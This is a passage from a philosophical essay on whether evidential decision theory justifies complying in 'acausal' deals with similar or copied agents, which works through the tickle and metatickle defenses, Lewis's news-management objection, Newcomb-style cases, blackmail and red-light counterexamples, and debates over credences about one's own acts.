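Ordinary probability theory assigns a probability of 1 to every logical truth. A deterministic program's output follows logically from its code and inputs, so an ideal reasoner who knew its own program and inputs would already be certain of its verdict and could not have the credence of 0.5 used in the illustration. A critic may conclude that the reply needs a special theory of logical uncertainty, which EDT doesn't contain.

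An evidentialist can answer that any agent with something to deliberate about falls short of this ideal. Once the agent has credences about calculations it hasn't finished, it can use conditional probabilities for them as it does for anything else. Oesterheld imagines a predictor who tells you that the hundredth digit of π is 7 if you raise your arm and 1 if you don't. He says that you can then "logically determine" the digit, but that you no longer can once you know it. Nobody can cause π to have a different digit, but an EDT agent who hoped for a 7 could still compare, as usual, its credence in a 7 given that it raises its arm with its credence given that it doesn't. It wouldn't have to separate its logical uncertainty from its factual uncertainty first.

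It is harder to say where these credences should come from. Oesterheld admits that general principles for how different agents' decisions correlate are hard to pin down, and he suspects that there is no simple solution short of a general account of how an agent that is part of the world should learn about it. He compares the problem to applying Kant's categorical imperative, which requires people to act only on maxims that they could will everyone to follow. Nobody seems to know precisely how to identify the maxim behind an act. He thinks that the question about correlations, unlike the one about maxims, has a correct answer, although it probably depends on the beliefs one starts with. A theory of logical dependence might therefore be very useful to an evidentialist as a source of credences, but it doesn't have to be part of evidential decision theory, just as the medical research that informs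 a smoker's credences about cancer doesn't have to be part of the smoker's decision theory.

EDT and a theory built on logical dependence do recommend different actions in some cases where the correlated event isn't the output of any reasoning. Suppose an engineer tosses a coin before building an agent. If it lands heads, he gives the agent a procedure that will comply in its coming choice, and puts 4 units in an account for it. If it lands tails, he gives it a procedure that will refuse, and leaves the account empty. Complying costs the agent 1, and there is no partner. The agent knows all this except how the coin landed. EDT values complying at 3 and refusing at 0, so it recommends complying. The theory built on logical dependence would presumably hold the probability of heads fixed, because the coin isn't running anything like the agent's procedure, and would recommend refusing.

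An evidentialist should give up the 1 unit here for the same reason that she complies with her twin. Some people will feel that the agent has no real choice because the engineer decided everything in advance, but the twins' programmer also fixed what they would do, and every agent's decision procedure was shaped by something outside it. Someone who would comply with a twin but keep the 1 unit here is relying on logical dependence and should probably abandon EDT.

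In the deal with a similar partner, both theories recommend complying while the verdict is open, so the deal doesn't force a choice between them. Oesterheld takes no side, arguing that this kind of cooperation works in most non-causal decision theories.

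## The objection that keeping the deal only manages the news

Even if self-knowledge doesn't screen off the evidence, an evidentialist still has to answer Lewis's objection that keeping the deal only manages the news. Suppose the agent knows its motives as well as anyone could, and its partner is still more likely to comply if the agent complies than if it refuses. A causal theorist can accept these probabilities and refuse the deal anyway. She agrees that the agent's compliance would be good news about the partner, but denies that good news about something the agent can't affect is a reason to act.

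The tickle and metatickle defenses aim to show that the evidential gap is zero, so a trader can answer them by finding a partner who stays correlated. Finding such a partner doesn't answer the news-management objection, which applies in full to exact copies, whose gap is 1. Raising the benefit doesn't weaken the objection either.

### News and effects

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, gave the causal view one of its classic statements. Gibbard and Harper start from the idea that a person facing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if she performed it. Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, gives their formula, in which the probability of a counterfactual conditional replaces the conditional probability that EDT uses:

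U(A) = Σ P(if I did A, S would happen) × D(S)

Here D(*S*) is the desirability of the outcome *S*. In the 1-and-4 deal, the agent has no influence on its partner, so "if I complied, my partner would comply" and "if I refused, my partner would comply" are equally probable. Complying therefore comes out worse by 1.

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis traces the dispute to two kinds of conditional. One-boxers are convinced by indicative ones, such as "if I take one box, I will be a millionaire", while two-boxers are convinced by counterfactual ones, such as "if I took only one box, I would be a thousand poorer than if I took both". An agent with an exact copy for a partner can accept both kinds. It can accept that if it complies, its partner complies, and that if it complied, it would be 1 unit worse off than if it refused. The two sides disagree about which kind of conditional should guide the choice.

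The disagreement shows up in the arithmetic. With probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18, EDT prefers complying by 1.56, which is the benefit times the gap, 2.56, minus the cost of 1. The 2.56 is news about what the partner is doing anyway. The loss of 1 is the only part of the difference that the agent brings about. CDT counts only that loss, and Lewis complained that a theory which also counts the rest recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, describes the complaint as being that EDT favours acts that bring good news even when they make the world worse than the alternatives would. (In an acausal deal, "worse" has to mean worse by the agent's own values, since complying does the partner some good.)

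An evidentialist can reply that an agent evaluating compliance should consider only possibilities in which it complies, and in those its partner probably complies too. If the agent instead uses the unconditional probability that its partner complies, it gives weight to situations that are unlikely given its own compliance. This reply isn't obviously foolish, so the causal theorist needs an argument against it beyond calling it "managing the news".

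### Why Newcomb's problem doesn't prove the charge

Lewis also said that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) argues that he was right about the theory but that Newcomb's problem is a poor case for proving it. Philosophers still disagree about the problem, so a critic can't assume that taking one box is a mistake. Some theories also recommend taking one box without treating the choice as news.

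Functional decision theory (FDT) is one of these. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. The predictor in Newcomb's problem has a model of that function, so if the output were different, the prediction would be too. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that FDT's expected utility formula looks just like CDT's. The two theories differ over which facts the agent should hold fixed. Another theory, cohesive decision theory, also leads to one-boxing, because it recommends whatever the agent would have wanted to bind itself to at the beginning of its life, before anyone had predicted anything.

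Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a prisoner should cooperate with her psychological twin because both will act on the conclusion they reach by the same reasoning. So someone persuaded that EDT only recommends managing the news can still keep a deal with her twin, but she needs a different reason from the one EDT gives.

### Paying to make bad news less informative

Isaacs and Levinstein therefore looked for a case in which EDT gives plainly bad advice that CDT and FDT both reject. Kidnappers holding John toss a fair coin in private. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before he finds out, he spends two rounds in a cell where a light flashes green or red. The light is 90% likely to be green if the coin landed heads, and 90% likely to be red if it landed tails. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the light so that it will certainly be red in any later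 round. His captors then erase his memory of the choice. John is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He is now looking at a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

If John doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that the coin landed tails. If he does pay, the light may be red only because he rigged it in the previous round, so red is weaker evidence of tails. Isaacs and Levinstein calculate that his probability of torture is then about 86.7%. Imagine 1,000 prisoners in John's position, with the coin landing tails for exactly half of them:

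| | Red flashes seen by prisoners facing torture | Red flashes seen by prisoners going free | Share seen by prisoners facing torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody pays** | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| **Everybody pays** | 945 | 145 | 86.7% |

The captors torture 500 prisoners in both rows. The payers have only added 90 red flashes, half of them in the cells of people who will go free. The group has spent $1,090 to make a red flash slightly weaker evidence that a prisoner will be tortured.

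EDT nevertheless recommends that John pay if avoiding torture is worth more than about $58 to him. This threshold is based on a price of nearly $2, since a payer who sees red usually pays in both rounds. CDT and FDT don't recommend paying, because neither John's act nor the output of his decision procedure affects the coin.

A person who pays to avoid evidence may be protecting herself from a choice she would make after seeing it. John isn't doing that, since his fate doesn't depend on any later decision. He pays to spoil his own source of information. Isaacs and Levinstein compare him to someone with migraines who gets reliable warnings from a company a day in advance. For an extra fee, the company will also send false warnings at random, so that each warning is less worrying. EDT wouldn't recommend buying the false warnings for the future, because they don't change the risk of migraines.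 But once a warning has arrived, it would be good news to learn that one had already bought them. In effect, John pays now to get evidence that he paid before.

The calculation depends on how John should reason when he doesn't know which round he is in. On one view, when he sees red he learns only that he sees red at least once. His probability of torture is then about 84% whether or not he pays, so under EDT he should keep his dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this problem by using a second coin to decide which round's light is bright and which is dim, so that no two flashes look alike. They argue that all the major views then give 90% and 86.7%.

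Isaacs and Levinstein also claim that no tickle could screen off the correlation, because what matters is John's actual choice and not any feeling that comes before it. This seems right as long as John is certain that his choices match. They say the case still works without this certainty, but that claim is less secure. John might know that he had settled on paying, and think that only an independent slip could make his two choices differ. Keeping his dollar at the last moment would then be no evidence that he had kept it in the other round, so he might as well keep it. Isaacs and Levinstein accept in a note that Jeffrey's ratifiability test would plausibly change EDT's advice, though they distrust the test because it sometimes rules out every option. The test wouldn't help a trader much, since it also rules out complying in the 1-and-4 deal.

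Holding fixed whatever explains a misleading correlation raises a similar difficulty. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that sophisticated evidentialists, including Eells and Jeffrey, in effect do this and so imitate causal reasoning. John would hold the coin fixed and see that he was paying for nothing. A trader would have to hold fixed the disposition or verdict that it shares with its partner, and would then gain nothing by complying. If it held the coin fixed but not the verdict, it would need a reason for treating them differently. Vassend warns that evidential and causal decision theory become indistinguishable if their followers may justify their probabilities in any way they like.

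### The blackmail case

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares had earlier devised another case in which an EDT agent pays for good news, published in 2015 as XOR Blackmail. In one version, the agent has invested in a company and thinks there is a 0.4% chance that a scandal will force out the chief executive, which would cost the agent $150 million. A researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts how the agent would respond to a demand for money. She sends the demand if and only if either there is no scandal and she predicts the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and she predicts the agent will refuse. The agent knows her policy, trusts her and considers her an excellent predictor.

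Suppose the demand is for $1 million and her predictions are perfect. Once the demand has arrived, an agent that pays loses $1 million and has no scandal, while an agent that refuses has a scandal and loses $150 million. EDT recommends paying, although paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. If the researcher were right only 90% of the time, the probability of a scandal would be about 0.04% if the agent paid and 3.5% if it refused, and the agent would still pay up to about $5 million.

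Agents who would pay have a scandal 0.4% of the time, like everyone else, and the rest of the time they receive the demand and pay it. Their average loss is about $1.6 million, compared with $0.6 million for agents who would refuse. An EDT agent that heard about the scheme in advance would try to block the researcher's messages. Blocking them is cheaper than paying her, but it is still an odd precaution, because the messages do no harm in themselves.

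A tickle defense saves the agent if the researcher bases her prediction on motives that the agent can examine for itself, because the agent can then work out what she predicted and will refuse to pay. Given the demand, a prediction that it would pay means that there is no scandal, and a prediction that it would refuse means that there is one, which paying wouldn't help. Refusing saves $1 million either way. The defense doesn't work against a researcher who runs the agent's whole decision procedure, because the agent doesn't know her prediction until it has finished deliberating.

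A defender might say that an EDT agent can work out in advance that EDT tells it to pay. It can then infer that the researcher predicted payment, in which case the demand proves there is no scandal, so the agent can refuse. But if the agent reliably reasons this way, the researcher will have predicted a refusal, and the agent's inference was wrong. The agent may also be unable to predict itself so confidently, and some proposed designs stop an agent from acting on a proof of what it will do. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the tickle defense can produce a version of EDT that smokes, but they think EDT fails for similar reasons in other problems where the defense doesn't help.

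This is awkward for the trader, who keeps its deal on the grounds that its motives don't reveal its verdict. If that is a good reply to the tickle defense, it also leaves the trader with a reason to pay the researcher. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that the blackmail case counts against EDT but consider their own case more damaging. Their case needs no exotic predictor, and in it John tampers directly with the signal that worries him.

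### Does the deal belong with these cases?

The trader could try to show that a deal is more like Newcomb's problem than like John's. The cases compare as follows, with EDT's advice given before any screening off:

| Case | EDT | CDT | FDT | Do people who accept the cost fare better on average? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Newcomb's problem** | One box | Both boxes | One box | Yes |
| **1-and-4 deal with an exact copy** | Comply | Refuse | Comply | Yes |
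| **Smoking lesion** | Abstain | Smoke | Smoke | Yes |
| **John's red light** | Pay | Don't pay | Don't pay | No |
| **Blackmail** | Pay | Refuse | Refuse | No |

John's choice is evidence about a choice in another round, just as the trader's is evidence about its partner's. (For readers who object to the memory loss, Isaacs and Levinstein suggest a version with a twin who always chooses as John does.) But the other choice doesn't benefit John. If he paid in the first round, he only made the second light meaningless. In a deal, the partner's choice produces the 4 units, so the trader's good news is about a decision that benefits it. In this respect the deal resembles Newcomb's problem, where the prediction puts the million in the box.

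This is a good defense of the deal but a poor defense of EDT, which multiplies utilities by conditional probabilities whether a correlated decision helps or only changes what the evidence means. Someone who wants to comply without paying for red lights needs another theory to distinguish the two cases. An evidentialist who won't use one could insist that John should pay, because torture is less likely given that he pays and given everything else he knows. She would then recommend a payment that leaves the whole group of prisoners poorer and no safer.

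The smoking lesion complicates matters, because people who abstain from smoking also fare better on average. To distinguish it from Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a follower of CDT two binding commitments: one to take only one box, effective before the prediction, and one to give up smoking, effective before the cancer spreads. She would accept the first because it makes the million much more likely, and reject the second because it does nothing for her health.

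A deal with a partner who will later predict the agent passes this test because committing to comply can influence the prediction, but a deal with a distant, similar reasoner fails because no commitment made here can influence what happens there. By this measure, ECL is closer to the smoking lesion than to Newcomb's problem. A follower of FDT would answer that the distant reasoner computes the same function as the agent, while the lesion does not. This is easy to accept for a deterministic copy, but harder for a stranger whose reasoning only partly overlaps with the agent's.

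### Riches and equal opportunity

One-boxers usually answer the charge that they are only managing the news by pointing out that they end up richer. The same argument applies to the deal, where two copies who follow EDT get 3 each and two who follow CDT get nothing. Lewis replied for the two-boxers that they never had a choice about the million, because the riches "were reserved for the irrational". He agreed with Gibbard and Harper that a good predictor who rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich.

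Lewis regretted that he couldn't make one-boxers accept this moral. He tried to devise a predictor who would do to them what Newcomb's predictor does to two-boxers, by leaving a million only for people he expects to violate EDT. Such a predictor is impossible, because once a chooser is convinced that the predictor rewards a certain act, that act has the highest conditional expected utility, so EDT recommends it rather than forbidding it. Lewis called the result a standoff.

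Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, tries to settle the dispute in favour of CDT. He describes a problem in which the million depends on whether an observer judged the chooser to have blue eyes. Blue-eyed Blue always takes one box and grows rich, while green-eyed Green always takes both and earns $1,000 each time. Blue still chooses badly, since she leaves $1,000 behind every time. EDT also recommends taking both boxes, because a person who knows her eye colour learns nothing more about it from her choice. Wells thinks the same is true of Newcomb's problem if the predictor relies on a brain scan that detects some property common among one-boxers. In his view, wealth is a sign of rationality only when people have had equal opportunities.

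Yudkowsky and Soares consider Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor responds only to the decision she expects, however the agent reaches it. Anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box, whereas nothing Green does can get it. The trader's case depends on the same contrast. If the partner's decision is a circumstance like eye colour, compliers are just lucky to have the partners they do. But in a deal between copies, no predictor or observer has handed out opportunities, and each refuser gets nothing because another agent followed the same reasoning to the same conclusion.

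Wells then offers a problem with equal opportunities in which followers of EDT do worse. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. The agent may take the box for free or, pointlessly, buy it for $3,000. A reliable predictor has forecast which it will do and has set a light accordingly. The light is on if the box holds the check and the forecast was "take", and off if the box holds the invoice and the forecast was "buy". Otherwise a second coin decides. The agent may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. If the predictor is perfect, an agent that looks has these expected values under EDT:

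| | Buy the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| **Light on** | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| **Light off** | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

If the light is on, buying proves that the box contains the check, and if it is off, taking the box for free proves that it contains the invoice. So an EDT agent that looks will buy the box either way, which loses $2,000 on average. It can foresee this, so it pays the fee, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. The same fair coin determines what the box contains for a CDT agent, which looks at the light, ignores it, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

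An evidentialist might object that the problem only shows how useful it would be to bind oneself in advance to looking and then taking the box for free. Wells answers that followers of CDT can't bind themselves either and still do better. Ahmed's more serious reply, which Isaacs and Levinstein accept, is that the two agents don't face the same decision problem, because they have different credences about what they will do later. Isaacs and Levinstein think their own case avoids this weakness, because payers and non-payers suffer torture equally often and the payers have less money.

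Even if Wells is right, his problem is an argument against EDT and not directly against complying. In his problem, followers of the two theories earn different amounts even though the coin treats them alike. In a deal, the opportunities are unequal, because a complier's partner is more likely to comply. The principle of equal opportunity therefore stops the trader from citing its greater wealth as a sign of rationality, but it doesn't show that refusing is rational. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* develops a causal theory on which the sign of rationality is the wealth people create in the long run, rather than the wealth they have. By this standard, the complier does badly for its own payoff, because complying always subtracts 1 from whatever its partner provides.

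### Betting on the past

Ahmed's case Betting on the Past challenges causal decision theory (CDT). Alice chooses between two bets on a proposition about the past. Bet 1 pays 10 only if the past was such as to cause her to take Bet 2, so everyone who takes Bet 1 loses 1, while everyone who takes Bet 2 wins 1. CDT still recommends Bet 1. Alice would be choosing a bet she knows she will lose, based on a comparison that includes payoffs of 10 and −10, which nobody ever receives.

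A causal theorist can give Wells's answer, that people who take Bet 2 all had the opportunity to win 10 and wasted it. The evidentialist will say that this was no opportunity, since nobody could have taken it unless the past had been different or a law of nature had failed. But in a deterministic world this is true of every act a person doesn't perform, so by that standard nobody ever has the opportunity to act differently. Whether that conclusion is acceptable is part of the debate about free will, which the causal theorist can't be expected to settle before choosing a bet.

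The exact copy in the 1-and-4 deal is in much the same position as Alice, since it knows it can never get the 4. Anyone who thinks Alice should take Bet 2 because the 10 is unattainable should therefore comply with the deal. The argument is weaker for partners who are only similar. If the partner complies with probability 0.18 when the agent refuses, some refusers do get 4, so the causal theorist is no longer weighing an impossible payoff. One could follow EDT when facts beyond the agent's influence settle what it will do, and CDT otherwise. An agent with that policy would keep the deal with an exact copy but would probably give up most of the weak correlations that ECL adds together.

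### Causation from the agent's standpoint

The news objection assumes that the agent has no control over its partner. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, questions the idea of causation behind this assumption. He begins with Lewis's own account of chance. Lewis held that a person should normally match her credence to the chance, so that she has credence one half that a fair coin will land heads, and that guiding credence in this way is part of what makes something a chance. But he allowed an exception for someone who has direct information about the outcome, for instance from a reliable crystal ball.

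Price argues that this exception conflicts with Lewis's support for CDT. In an invented example, a gambler may choose one of two free tickets on the toss of a fair coin. The first pays $11 for heads and $1 for tails, and the second pays $10 for heads and nothing for tails. A seer whom she trusts completely tells her that the coin will land tails if she takes the first ticket and heads if she takes the second. If her credences follow the seer, as Lewis allows, she should expect $1 from the first ticket and $10 from the second. EDT therefore recommends the second ticket, while CDT recommends the first because her choice doesn't influence the coin and the first ticket pays $1 more however the coin lands.

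Price's remedy is to link causation to credence, as Lewis linked chance to credence. He holds that part of what makes something causation is that beliefs about it constrain the conditional credences EDT uses. On this view, Newcomb's problem involves a strange case of causation rather than a strange divergence between causation and evidence. A one-boxer who accepts this isn't managing the news about something beyond her control, because the million depends on her choice in the only sense that matters to an agent. Leslie's notion of "quasi-causing" didn't go this far.

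Price expects both sides to call this a verbal trick, since renaming a relation can't make an irrational act rational. He defends the proposal partly by arguing that it explains why facts about causes should matter to people who have to act. Causal theorists have also disputed the cases that motivate it. *Decision and foreknowledge* examines choices in which an agent knows about a future event because that event caused the knowledge. Lewis thought such choices were much more problematic for decision theory than Newcomb's problem, but the paper concludes that a version of CDT can handle them without facing any new threat.

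Price's proposal helps traders less than it first appears to. He recommends taking one box only in the most "supernatural" versions of Newcomb's problem and sides with the causal theorists in more realistic ones. Nothing supernatural connects two distant agents who think alike because similar histories shaped them, so on his account their correlation may well have the same status as the smoker's. An exact copy is a better candidate, because nothing the agent learns about itself short of its decision screens off the correlation. If this is the right way to apply the account, it defends a deal against the charge of news management only when the agent's self-knowledge has already failed to screen off the correlation.

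## Whether an agent can know its decision before making it

The trader's reply to the tickle defense works only while the agent is unsure of its verdict. The metatickle defense holds that an agent becomes surer of its verdict as it deliberates, so its choice gives it less and less evidence about its partner. Both arguments assume that an agent can be more or less confident about what it will do. Spohn wrote in 1977 that it was absurd to say that people have probabilities for things under their own control. Isaac Levi's slogan for the same idea was "deliberation crowds out prediction". If they are right, both the trader and the metatickle theorist have to restate their arguments.

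### The case against probabilities for one's own acts

Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* separates two versions of the claim. The weak thesis is that an agent does not give a probability of 0 or 1 to any option it is choosing between. The strong thesis is that the agent gives those options no probabilities at all. Onlookers may still assign them, and Levi allows the agent to do so before it starts to deliberate. The strong thesis is controversial, but the weak one is easy to sympathise with, since someone who is certain that she will refuse a deal is hardly still considering it.

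Spohn's simplest argument against assigning probabilities to the acts an agent is choosing between is that they don't affect the choice. The agent chooses the act whose expected results it likes best, however likely it thought that act was. He also argued that bets can't reveal these probabilities, as they can others. Suppose an agent thinks that refusing a deal is better than complying by 1. If someone offers it a bet on its own compliance that costs 10 and pays 12, the profit of 2 outweighs the loss of 1 from complying, so it buys the bet and complies. A bet that costs 1 and pays 1.2 has the same odds, but the profit is too small, so the agent declines. Its willingness to bet depends on the profit and not on the odds, so it reveals no probability.

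Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, concludes instead that a deliberating agent has no credences about which option she will choose, because such credences would make her theory of choice vacuous. Suppose an agent prefers complying and is offered a bet that pays 1 if she complies. Since she controls both the purchase and the act, she can buy the bet, comply and collect, so she should be willing to pay any price up to 1. If her betting rate is her credence, she is certain that she will comply. But then refusing is no longer a serious possibility for her, and Levi doesn't count it as an option. The only options left are those her theory of choice already approves, so the theory never rules anything out.

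### Replies from Rabinowicz, Hájek and Joyce

Rabinowicz objects that an agent can be willing to bet on an action and perform it without being willing to take the bet alone. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be happy to swerve and accelerate, but he should not accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Levi answers that an agent who really controls the combination of bet and action cannot have such doubts. Rabinowicz had already conceded that a deliberating agent has no ordinary betting rates for its options. He concludes that betting rates are a poor measure of credence whenever the offer of a bet changes what a person is likely to do. In an example from Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, a man who falls asleep every night becomes much less confident of doing so once a million dollars depends on it, but this does not show that he had no credence about it before.

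Hájek makes another objection to Levi's argument that matters more for acausal trade. An agent can be certain that she will choose rationally without being certain which choice is rational. Working that out takes time, and every option remains a serious possibility until she has done so. Levi could reply that an ideal reasoner would see the answer at once, but such a reasoner would have nothing to deliberate about. The acausal trader draws the same distinction between knowing one's motives and knowing what one will decide.

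Some of Hájek's other objections concern what would happen to an agent's other beliefs if she had no credence about her own choice. A person choosing between two jobs naturally thinks she is more likely to take one of them when its salary goes up by $10,000, even while she is still deciding. If she had a credence about her choice yesterday, starting to deliberate gives her no evidence to justify dropping it. And if she believes that her twin will choose as she does, she would have to give up her credence about the twin's choice too, because it would give her one about her own. Hájek also imagines someone who knows that she is one of two agents facing decisions but not which one. She would have to give up her credences about both agents' choices. Exact copies in separate rooms could easily be in that position.

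Price defended the ban by arguing that a deliberating agent has no evidence about what she will choose, or that her authority over the choice overrides any evidence. Hájek replied that this authority gives her more evidence than anyone else has. She may notice a slight inclination, or "tickle", that no onlooker can detect.

Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, holds that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own acts. He was answering Jeffrey, who had come to think that people facing Newcomb's problem can't regard their choices as causes of outcomes, and so can't see themselves as choosing freely. Joyce thinks an agent's beliefs about her act are so closely tied to its immediate causes that she can create evidence that outweighs any earlier correlation. He concludes that Newcomb problems are real decisions and that EDT gets them wrong. His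 defense of self-prediction therefore helps the case for acausal trade, but he would presumably refuse to trade.

Hájek and Rabinowicz seem to have the stronger argument that these credences are possible. Levi himself says that an agent could have them without incoherence, but that they would be a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. Whether they are useless in an acausal deal depends on how closely the two partners match.

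### What the ban would mean for a deal

The ban appears at first to put an end to EDT. The usual definition of a conditional probability is a ratio:

P(partner complies | agent complies) = P(both comply) / P(agent complies)

An agent that obeys the ban on assigning credences to its own acts may still condition on those acts. Rabinowicz points out that an agent could have conditional credences without the unconditional ones, provided that the missing values could be filled in consistently. Levi also accepts theories that evaluate an act by the probabilities of its consequences given that act. The conditional credences would be undefined, however, if they were defined as ratios with the missing unconditional credences as denominators.

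It would have to give up a good deal else. Let *x* be the agent's credence that it will comply, *r* its credence that its partner will, and *p* and *q* the partner's probabilities of complying if the agent complies and if it refuses. Then

x = (r − q) / (p − q)

Since *r* = *xp* + (1 − *x*)*q*, if *p* is 0.82, *q* is 0.18 and *r* is 0.7, then *x* must be about 0.81. An agent that is not allowed to assign a value to *x* is therefore not allowed to assign one to *r* either, unless the evidential gap, *p* − *q*, is zero.

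Conditional credences can also fix *x* without any help from *r*, as Rabinowicz shows, if they run in both directions. In a deal between similar agents they probably do, since whatever makes the partner's act evidence about the agent's also makes the agent's evidence about the partner's. With the same numbers,

x = 0.82r + 0.18(1 − r)

r = 0.82x + 0.18(1 − x)

and the only solution is that both are 0.5. To obey the ban, the agent would have to drop at least one of these four conditional credences, although it has equally good grounds for all of them. Exact copies are an exception. For them, both equations reduce to x = r, which any value satisfies, so a copy can obey the ban and keep a gap of 1.

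Levi uses a similar point to dismiss Newcomb's problem. The problem usually specifies the predictor's reliability as the probability of a choice given the prediction, but EDT needs the probability of the prediction given the choice. Converting one to the other requires an unconditional probability for the prediction, which then implies a probability for the act. In a deal, suppose an agent knows only that it will match its partner with probability 0.9, whichever act the partner performs. If its credence that the partner complies is 0.5, the gap is 0.8. If that credence is 0.99, the gap is only about 0.08. Without such a credence, the agent cannot calculate the gap. Levi concludes that these are not proper decision problems. A trader can answer that the argument from similarity supplies *p* and *q* directly, which is true for exact copies.

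The ban would also block the metatickle defense. If an agent isn't allowed to turn its current leaning into a credence about its own act, it can't use that leaning to draw a conclusion about its partner.

According to Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction*, the claim is that a deliberating agent may not rationally take predictions of its own conduct into account. A trader might prefer this wording because it allows the agent to have the credence but not to use it. Hájek reports that Price has more recently made a similar suggestion, that an agent's credences about its options are "muted" and don't guide its decision. But the trader needs a reason to ignore something it believes. Levi's reason is that these credences play no part in calculating expected utility, which isn't true when the partners are slightly unreliable.

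### How confidence in the verdict changes the gap

The shared-verdict example from earlier can illustrate this. There, each agent made independent mistakes with probability 0.1 and had a credence of 0.5 that the verdict would be "comply". Now let the chance of a mistake be *e* and the credence *v*. The agent's probability of complying is then

m = v(1 − e) + (1 − v)e

and the gap is

gap = v(1 − v)(1 − 2e)² / [m(1 − m)]

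The denominator is the variance of the agent's own act, which comes from both its uncertainty about the verdict and the chance of a mistake. The numerator is the part that comes from the verdict, the only part the agent shares with its partner. So the gap is the fraction of the agent's uncertainty about its own act that comes from uncertainty about the verdict.

| Chance of a mistake | Gap if *v* = 0.5 | Gap if *v* = 0.9 | Gap if *v* = 0.99 | Gap if *v* = 0.999 |
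|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 in 10** | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| **1 in 100** | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| **1 in 1,000** | 0.996 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| **None** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the 1-and-4 deal, the agent should comply if the gap exceeds 0.25. With a 1-in-10 chance of a mistake, the gap falls to 0.25 when *v* is about 0.951. It also falls to 0.25 when *v* is about 0.049, because confidence in refusing narrows the gap just as much. When *v* is 0.99, the partner complies with probability 0.90 if the agent complies and 0.83 if it refuses, so complying is worth about 2.60 and refusing about 3.33. An agent that is almost sure its procedure will select compliance should therefore refuse, because its refusal would most likely result from a mistake of its own, and its partner doesn't share its mistakes.

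An agent that sees this becomes less sure that the verdict is "comply", which widens the gap again. It could end up hovering near 0.951, much like the undecided agent in Skyrms's model.

When mistakes are rare and the agent is nearly sure that the verdict is "comply", a simpler formula is close enough. If *d* is the agent's remaining doubt, 1 − *v*, the gap is roughly

d / (d + e)

The 1-and-4 deal is worth keeping if the agent's doubt about its verdict is more than about a third of its chance of failing to carry that verdict out. An agent that is 99% sure of its verdict has a strong reason to comply if it carries out its decisions 999 times in 1,000, but almost no reason if it carries them out 9 times in 10.

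Oddly, this means that an experienced trader can have reason to refuse when a novice with the same procedure should comply. Hájek points out that people's past choices in similar situations are evidence about what they will choose next. Suppose an agent's procedure has reached "comply" in each of a thousand similar deals, which makes the agent about 99.9% sure of doing so again. If it makes mistakes 1% of the time, the gap is only 0.09, so it should refuse. If the partner's compliance were worth 100, the agent would need a gap of only 0.01 and should comply.

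Exact copies are different because they make no independent mistakes. With *e* at zero, the gap is 1 for every value of *v* strictly between 0 and 1, so the agent may be as confident as it likes, short of certainty. *Decision and foreknowledge* gives an example with the same structure. A perfect predictor has put $100 in each of two boxes if it foresaw that the chooser would take the left one, and $10 in each if it foresaw the right. As she wavers, her confidence that the boxes hold $100 rises and falls with her confidence that she will take the left one. EDT values the left box at $100 and the right at $10 throughout. (The paper sides with CDT, on which neither box is better, and argues that she controls only her own credence and not the money.)

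So confidence weakens the case for trading with a near copy but not with an exact one. The illustration favours the metatickle in one respect, because all mistakes in it are independent. If two near copies tended to make mistakes on the same occasions, more of the gap would remain.

The strong thesis also affects exact and near copies differently. An exact copy doesn't need a value for *v*, because its gap is 1 whatever *v* is. A near copy that is not allowed to assign *v* a value can't tell whether its gap is 0.64 or 0.07. A trader who adopts the ban to escape the metatickle can therefore no longer calculate what a near copy's compliance is evidence for.

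### Conditioning on an act of probability zero

If an agent makes no mistakes and is certain that its verdict is "comply", the formula gives zero divided by zero. Lewis raised this problem for agents who know what they will do. EDT gives no answer until the agent finds another way to estimate how its partner would act if it refused.

Hájek has long argued against defining conditional probability as a ratio. He would treat it as basic, so that it can have a value even when the condition has a probability of zero or none at all. For example, the probability of a proposition given itself should be 1 even then. Levi's version of the weak thesis also allows for acts with a probability of zero, since he thinks they can still be serious possibilities. He compares them to an infinite series of fair coin tosses in which the proportion of heads doesn't converge to one half, which has a probability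 of zero but isn't logically impossible.

With conditional probabilities of this kind, an exact copy that is certain to comply can still believe that if it refuses, its partner refuses too, so its gap is 1. But the laws of probability don't require this belief. Another agent in the same position could take a refusal as a sign that it alone had malfunctioned and still expect its partner to comply, which makes its gap 0.

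The illustration shows where the two answers come from. If *v* is fixed below 1 and the probability of a mistake approaches 0, the gap approaches 1. If mistakes have some small fixed probability and *v* approaches 1, the gap approaches 0. An agent that is certain both of its verdict and that it will carry it out has to judge whether an unexpected refusal would more likely mean that its procedure had returned "refuse" after all or that it had failed to carry out the verdict.

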